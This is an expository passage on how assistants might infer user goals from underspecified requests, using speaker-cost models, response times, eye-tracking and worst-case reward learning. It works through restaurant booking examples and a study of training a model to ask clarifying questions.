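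People distinguished between the speakers when they asked questions. The 40 participants who asked any questions asked them on 37.1% of trials with Lisa and 27.5% of trials with Pia. However, they lost no points for asking and received no answers, and the figures exclude the half of the sample who never asked. The figures show that people noticed the difference, but not that they would have scored better than the models.

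When Bila and colleagues asked the models to compare the two speakers, the models also recognized that Pia was easier to follow, but wrongly attributed this to Lisa leaving out more information. In the speaker model, omitting more details would suggest a higher cost, while omitting details that the listener can't guess correctly would suggest a less careful choice of message. An assistant that confused high cost with carelessness might conclude that a careless user dislikes typing, and keep filling in the gaps with its own guesses. All three models date from 2025, so later ones may do better.

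### What the experimenters had already settled

In all of these experiments, the researchers settled most of the explanation before the listener received a message. Players in the flower game knew every price and knew their partner wanted points. People who interpreted the child's messages knew that the child was trying to identify one of three objects, and had no reason to think that one picture was harder to send than another. In the gumball videos, the speaker was describing a probability that participants could see for themselves.

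The flower game would be much harder if the receiver didn't know the prices. The sender might have chosen "flower" to mean the tulip because its name was expensive, to mean the daisy because its name was expensive, or without much thought. The 74.1% success rate was measured with announced prices, so we can't infer from it how often receivers would find the right explanation without them. Open conversation is harder still, because speakers can choose from countless messages and listeners rarely find out whether they guessed correctly.

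The results therefore support only the claim that people often change their interpretation when they know that a message was costly to send or that its sender may not have chosen it well. They don't show that people can work out a stranger's costs, rationality and goals together from what the stranger says. A friend who correctly guesses why you didn't mention step-free access may be relying on having seen you use a wheelchair, or on knowing that you hate typing, rather than on anything in the message.

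## Observations that separate the explanations, and acting without them

Developers can deliberately collect this kind of background knowledge by watching the same person write requests under different conditions, timing their hesitation, and seeing what they do after the assistant acts. Each observation helps determine a different unknown, if certain other things stay constant.

### Changing the conditions of a request

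Take a user who needs step-free access and books through two websites. On a general site, they expect a listener to guess this need one time in 20, so stating it gains log 20, or 3.00 nats. On a site for older travelers, they expect a listener to guess it one time in five, so stating it gains only 1.61. Typing the extra words costs 2, speaking them costs nothing, and α = 1. The speaker model then predicts how often the user mentions step-free access:

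| | Typing | Voice |
|---|---|---|
| General site | 73% | 95% |
| Site for older travelers | 40% | 83% |

Suppose the developers know these four rates but not α or the cost. Moving from the site for older travelers to the general one raises the log-odds by 1.39, whichever way the user enters the request. The gain from stating the need also rises by 1.39 nats, and the cost cancels because it is the same on both sites, so α must be 1. This assumes that the user knows who visits each site and wants step-free access equally on both.

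Switching from typing to voice raises the log-odds by 2 on either site. Dividing this by α gives the extra cost of typing, 2 nats. This assumes that the user's wish stays the same and that the device changes only the cost.

The table allows a partial check on the device. If people chose their words less carefully when speaking, with an α of 0.5, they would mention step-free access 82% of the time on the general site and 69% on the other. The log-odds for voice would differ by only 0.69 between the sites, so the developers would notice that α had changed.

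Voice may have its own cost, since saying "step-free access" aloud in an office can be more embarrassing than typing it. The comparison between devices then gives only the difference between the costs of speaking and typing. If the user puts an unknown weight on being understood, the comparison between sites again gives only α multiplied by that weight.

Experimenters can avoid this by assigning the goals and paying a fixed sum whenever the listener understands, so each participant has a known reason to be clear. If two assigned goals reward the longer message differently, the experimenters can then calculate α and the cost, as in the earlier example with known goals. If developers believe α and the cost are the same in the person's own requests, they can use these values there, leaving only the goal unknown.

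Adding a new message can help separate different kinds of habit. In Engh's economic model, people lean towards options they often encounter and options they usually choose, and a parameter η between 0 and 1 sets the balance. Suppose a new option arrives without changing how often people encounter two existing options relative to each other. Any change in the log-odds between those two in given circumstances must then come from the tendency towards usual choices, and it equals 1 − η times the change in their overall log-odds. If the overall log-odds shift by 0.5 and the log-odds in given circumstances shift by 0.2, η is 0.6.

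A booking app could try this by adding a wheelchair icon. The plain speaker model predicts that the icon will leave the odds between the two typed requests unchanged, so a shift would be evidence against the model.

### Response times

Economists have also used the time people take to decide. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) starts from the fact that researchers cannot infer anything about preferences from noisy choices without assuming something about the noise.

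In their example, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-20 chance of winning 20. The person's attitude to risk varies between occasions, and they take the sure payment 60% of the time. The gamble is still worth slightly more to them on average, because they like it a great deal when they choose it. A researcher who assumes that the noise is symmetric will wrongly conclude that they prefer the sure payment.

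Response times can correct this mistake if people decide faster when the options differ more in value. Psychologists have found this pattern in tasks as different as comparing two numbers and choosing a favorite color. Let p be the share of decisions in favor of option x, and let F(t) be the share of decisions for a given option that the person makes within time t. If

p × F_x(t) ≥ (1 − p) × F_y(t) at every t

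then x is worth at least as much as y on average. In words, x must be at least level with y at every point on the clock. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove this without assuming any particular shape for the noise.

If the noise is symmetric, response times also give information about the strength of a preference. Suppose a person chooses x in a share p of decisions, and let v be the average difference in value in favor of x. The difference falls below zero in a share 1 − p of decisions and, by symmetry, exceeds 2v equally often. Larger differences produce faster decisions, so the decisions with a difference above 2v are the fastest (1 − p)/p of the choices of x. The response time at that cutoff is the time the person needs when the difference is exactly 2v. A shorter time means a larger v.

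Suppose two users each mention step-free access in 73% of their bookings. One has a net benefit of 1 from mentioning it and an α of 1, and the other has a net benefit of 0.5 and an α of 2. If both users' speed depends on value in the same way, the first user will take less time than the second to make the fastest 37% of their decisions to mention it. Response times can therefore distinguish a stronger preference from more careful choice.

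How quickly a customer decides what to say reflects their preference between messages, which can differ from their preference between tables. The customer who wanted step-free access more than a window table would still decide more quickly to ask for the window, because it was much easier to mention. An assistant that treated speed as a measure of desire would rank the two wishes in the wrong order, so it still needs to know the speaker's costs.

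Typing also interferes with the measurement. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues allow for independent errors in the recorded times, as long as these don't systematically reverse the link between value and speed. Typing time could reverse it, because it adds several seconds to the longer message only. Developers could stop the clock at the first keystroke, but some people decide what to say while they type. The theorems also cover only choices between two options, whereas a user can word a request in countless ways.

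Habit is a more serious problem, because someone who sends "book a table" by reflex does so quickly, and the method would wrongly count that speed as a sign of a strong preference for leaving out step-free access. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues acknowledge that impulsive tendencies make response times harder to interpret. In *Who Likes It More?*, Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani (2025) apply response times to surveys and also estimate bias in people's answers, which may eventually help with such habits.

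### Eye movements and reluctance to lie

In *Pinocchio's Pupil*, Wang, Spezio and Camerer (2009) used eye-tracking to study a question close to the one about cost and rationality. In their game, a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and sent a number to a receiver, who then picked a number. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number. The sender earned most if the receiver's pick exceeded the secret number by 0, 1 or 2, depending on the round.

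When this gap was 2, standard game theory predicted that messages would convey nothing. Senders were more honest than predicted, and the correlation between the secret numbers and the receivers' picks was about 0.3. The senders may have been reluctant to lie, which amounts to a cost on false messages, or they may have reasoned only a step or two ahead about what the receiver would believe.

Senders' pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. This fits both explanations, because guilt and mental effort can each widen the pupils. Where they looked gives more support to limited reasoning. Senders looked about five times as long at the payoffs for the true number as at those for any other number, as if they had trouble imagining a receiver who didn't know it. They also tended to look at the payoffs needed for the number of reasoning steps their messages implied.

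Wang and colleagues offer another argument against guilt. When the gap was 2, the senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs misstated the number by an average of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for the rest. If looking at someone's payoffs is a sign of caring about them, guilt should have made these senders misstate the number less. But a sender planning a convincing lie also needs to know what the receiver wants, and in this version of the game senders had to compare the two players' payoffs to work out the gap.

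The researchers call the study exploratory, and they successfully tracked the eyes of only 22 of their 60 participants. They don't rule out an emotional cost of lying. Still, they estimate that receivers could have earned 16% to 21% more by using the senders' eye movements along with their messages, so where a speaker looks carries information about what they know and haven't said.

Few assistants will have an eye-tracker, but a booking site could record whether a user opened the menu of access needs before leaving it blank. A user who opened it had seen the option, so the site could rule out the explanation that they never thought of it.

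### Drafts, corrections and later choices

A deleted draft is informative for a similar reason. If a user types "with step-free access" and then removes it, they had thought of the phrase and already typed it, so the effort of typing can't explain the deletion. They could have been embarrassed, wanted privacy or changed their mind. If a user goes back to add the phrase to a finished request, stating the need was probably worth the extra work to them. Both inferences assume that the edit was deliberate. One objection to reading deleted text is that the user may have deleted it because they didn't want the assistant to know.

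The user's later choices are the most direct evidence of their goal. Suppose the assistant offers a restaurant with steps five minutes away and a similar one without steps fifteen minutes away. If the user picks the second, avoiding steps is probably worth at least ten minutes' travel to them. Varying the distances over several bookings would show roughly how much extra travel they would accept to avoid steps. Both inferences assume that the user noticed the steps, considered both restaurants and wanted the same thing as when they wrote the request.

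A correction such as "no, I need step-free access" establishes the user's goal, whatever their costs and rationality. A missing correction is much weaker evidence, because complaining takes effort too. The user may have phoned the restaurant themselves or abandoned their plans. A developer who counts every uncorrected booking as a success is again assuming that speaking takes no effort.

### From the experiment to the workplace

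The main threat to all these methods is that cost and α may change outside the experiment, even for the same person. A participant who is instructed to ask for step-free access reveals nothing about themselves by asking, has no other work to do, and earns money for being clear. At work, the same person may be embarrassed to ask and in a hurry.

Suppose an experiment correctly measures a person's cost as 0.5 and their α as 2, but at work the same person has a cost of 2 and an α of 1. If the strength of their wish is 3, they will mention it in 73% of their work bookings. An assistant that uses the experimental values will estimate the strength as 0.5 + (1/2) × 1 = 1, a third of the true value. A larger experiment would measure the 0.5 and the 2 more precisely but would not reduce this error.

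It would be safer to measure people in the setting where the assistant will serve them. For example, a booking app could occasionally ask users after a meal whether they had needed step-free access. Their original requests would be messages with known goals, written under ordinary conditions. Developers could fit the cost and α to some of these requests and test whether the same values predict the rest.

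### Stable estimates that the data haven't determined

If the data don't determine the parameters, fitting software may give very different answers each time it runs. A common remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty for large parameter values. This penalty, or a prior that favors small values, makes the answers stable, but the data still don't determine the parameters.

Suppose a customer mentions step-free access in 73 of 100 bookings, and we know that α = 1. We can then infer that the strength of the wish, w, exceeds the cost, C, by about 1. If costs can't be negative and the software adds a small penalty proportional to w² + C², it will estimate w ≈ 1 and C ≈ 0, and will do so again with next year's bookings. The customer's true values could be w = 3 and C = 2, which fit the bookings equally well but have a larger penalty.

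Profiling a parameter exposes the problem. The developer fixes w at one value, lets the software find the best cost for that value, and records the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the bookings. They then repeat this for other values of w:

| Fixed value of w | Best log-likelihood, cost unknown | Log-likelihood if the cost is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −58.3 | −104.3 |
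| 2 | −58.3 | −69.3 |
| 3 | −58.3 | −58.3 |
| 4 | −58.3 | −66.7 |
| 5 | −58.3 | −85.9 |

The middle column is flat, so these values of w all fit the bookings equally well. The bookings do set a lower limit, because the cost can't be negative and the log-likelihood would fall for values of w below 1. Once the developer knows the cost, the log-likelihood has a clear peak at w = 3. By the usual rule, the values of w whose log-likelihood is within about 1.9 of the maximum form an approximate 95% interval, from about 2.6 to 3.5.

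The developer has to leave out the penalty or prior when drawing the profile. Otherwise the middle column would peak at 1, and the penalty would look like evidence. A very gently sloping profile is a sign of weak identification. Some values then fit the data slightly better than others, but the difference is so small that a minor change in the model could move the peak a long way.

### Three ways to act on an ambiguous request

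An assistant may have to act before anyone has made these measurements. Suppose it receives "book a table" and two settings, both with α = 1, remain plausible. The probability that the user needs step-free access, P(B), is 4% if mentioning it has a cost of 0 and 13% if mentioning it has a cost of 2. Booking a table with steps for someone who can't use them carries a loss of 10, and asking a question carries a loss of 1. For now, we assume that the user will answer fully.

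When P(B) is 4%, booking an ordinary table without asking has an expected loss of 0.4, so asking isn't worthwhile. At 13%, the expected loss is 1.3, so the assistant should ask. The two options are equally good at 10%.

The simplest policy is to pick one setting and act as if it were true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) reports that most methods for learning what people want do this. They select an arbitrary member of the "feasible set", which contains every reward function consistent with the evidence, and optimize for it without estimating how much could go wrong. A developer who happened to set the cost to zero would get an assistant that never asked about access, and might not realize that an arbitrary choice had caused this.

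If the two settings are equally likely after the assistant reads the request, averaging over them gives a P(B) of 8.5% and an expected cost of 0.85 for not asking, so the assistant should book without asking. It should ask if the probability of the higher-cost setting exceeds two thirds. As with the regular customer's wish, that probability comes at least partly from a prior that the bookings may never correct.

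Guarding against the worst case means choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. Booking without asking could have an expected cost of 1.3, while asking never costs more than 1, so the assistant should ask. Lazzati and Metelli recommend this approach because they assume no probabilities over the feasible set and so cannot average over it.

They also calculate the loss that could remain after the best such choice, and call it the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. This can be more useful than knowing whether a goal is identifiable. If every goal in the set leads to the same booking, the uninformativeness is zero and the assistant can ignore the ambiguity.

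A cautious estimate doesn't have to match any of the candidates. If a customer's wish to avoid steps has a strength of either 0.5 or 3, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is 1.75, which is wrong by 1.25 in both cases. This is a sensible number for deciding how far the customer should travel to avoid steps, but a poor description of what they want.

The result also depends on which unknowns the assistant takes the worst case over. In the calculation above, it took the worst case over the cost but kept a probability for each goal. Lazzati and Metelli's method takes the worst case over the goals. With that method, booking without asking could lose the full 10 because the short request is compatible with goal B, so the assistant would ask even if only one user in a million needed step-free access. By the same reasoning, it would have to ask about every allergy and every reason for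 disliking a restaurant.

For everyday requests, it seems better to use probabilities supported by evidence, such as a survey of how many diners need step-free access, and to assume the worst only about values nobody has measured. Planning strictly for the worst case across possible goals makes more sense when the possible harm is severe and asking a question is a small burden by comparison.

### Choosing a question

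An assistant that decides to ask a question must also choose which one. The database system that Chan and colleagues built generates many possible interpretations of a request and groups those that would return the same result. It then asks the question that should most reduce its uncertainty about the user's meaning. This keeps the number of questions low, but it treats all misunderstandings as equally bad.

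Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, instead define the value of a question by its effect on the outcome:

value of asking = expected result of acting after the answer − expected result of acting now

Suppose the assistant doesn't know whether the user wants to sit indoors or outdoors, considers both equally likely, and would lose 1 by guessing wrong. Asking about this would resolve one bit of uncertainty and reduce the expected loss by 0.5. With P(B) at 13%, asking about step-free access would resolve only 0.56 bits but reduce the expected loss by 1.3. A system that maximized information would therefore ask about seating, while one that maximized value would ask about step-free access.

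### Training an assistant on users who lose patience

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to ask users about the image they wanted and then write a prompt for an image generator. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid one to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request. A second language model played the user and answered questions from the full description. Qwen3-8B's reward was the share of hidden details it recovered.

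Some of the simulated users answered every question. Others stopped at a random point, after answering about two thirds of the questions on average. The researchers expected that an assistant trained on impatient users would learn to ask its most valuable questions first. They compared it with an assistant trained on patient users and with the original model, allowing one question per hidden detail:

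| Assistant | Details recovered, patient users | Details recovered, no questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.7% | 14.8% |
| Trained on patient users | 78.2% | 13.6% |
| Trained on impatient users | 76.4% | 18.2% |

Training helped a great deal, and nearly all of the improvement depended on asking questions. But training with impatient users gave no clear advantage, even when the test users were also impatient. In that test, the assistant trained on impatient users recovered 65.9% of the details, compared with 69.1% for the one trained on patient users.

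The researchers then ran a preregistered study with 76 people to test the assistant trained on patient users. Each person looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a similar image and answered up to 15 questions, stopping when they chose. They answered an average of 2.8 questions from the trained assistant and 4.9 from the original model. The trained assistant's images resembled the photographs more closely, and rounds were about a minute and a half shorter. However, its questions were about 21 words longer and people's answers about 17 words longer, so the drop in questions overstates how much effort people saved.

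The study is good evidence that a model can learn to ask more useful questions, but weaker evidence that it can learn when to ask. The training reward included no penalty for asking a question, and in the human study the assistant kept asking until the person stopped it. In tests with simulated users where the trained assistants chose when to stop, the assistants asked fewer questions than there were hidden details and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less. The human participants also had a photograph in front of them throughout, whereas someone choosing a restaurant may not have settled on what they want.

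People also behaved differently from the simulated users in a way that affects how an assistant should interpret silence. The simulated users' patience didn't depend on what they had left to say, so an assistant could learn nothing about the missing details from when they stopped. Pranav M R and colleagues suggest that real people may stop once they feel they have communicated enough, in which case stopping is evidence that nothing important is missing. But a person who is tired of answering may stop with important details unsaid, and the assistant sees the same silence in both cases.

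### Answers have costs too

The calculation for the booking assumed that the user would answer fully. But an answer is also a message, so the user again weighs its value against the cost of giving it. Chan and colleagues include an utterance cost in their model of the user's first request, but their system treats each answer as exact and discards every interpretation that conflicts with it.

Suppose a share q of the users who need step-free access say so when the assistant asks, and the assistant books an ordinary table for the rest. Asking then reduces the average loss by 10 × P(B) × q. With P(B) at 13% and a loss of 1 from asking, the question is worthwhile only if q is above 77%.

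Some users will reply "just book something". If this reply is equally common among users who do and don't need step-free access, P(B) stays at 13%. If 10% of those who don't need it reply this way, but 40% of those who do give the same reply out of embarrassment, P(B) rises to 37%. If only 2% of those who need it reply this way, and the other group's rate is still 10%, P(B) falls to about 3%. The assistant can't tell from the reply which case applies, and asking again would use up more of the user's patience.

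The wording of the question can reduce the problem. "Do you have any requirements?" leaves the user to do the same work as before. A yes-or-no question makes both answers equally easy to type, but saying "yes" to a question about disability may still be awkward. The assistant could instead ask, "Street level or upstairs?" Both answers are short and neither reveals anything personal. If the street-level table has no steps, it suits both a user who needs step-free access and one who simply likes to sit downstairs, and the assistant can book it without learning the user's reason.
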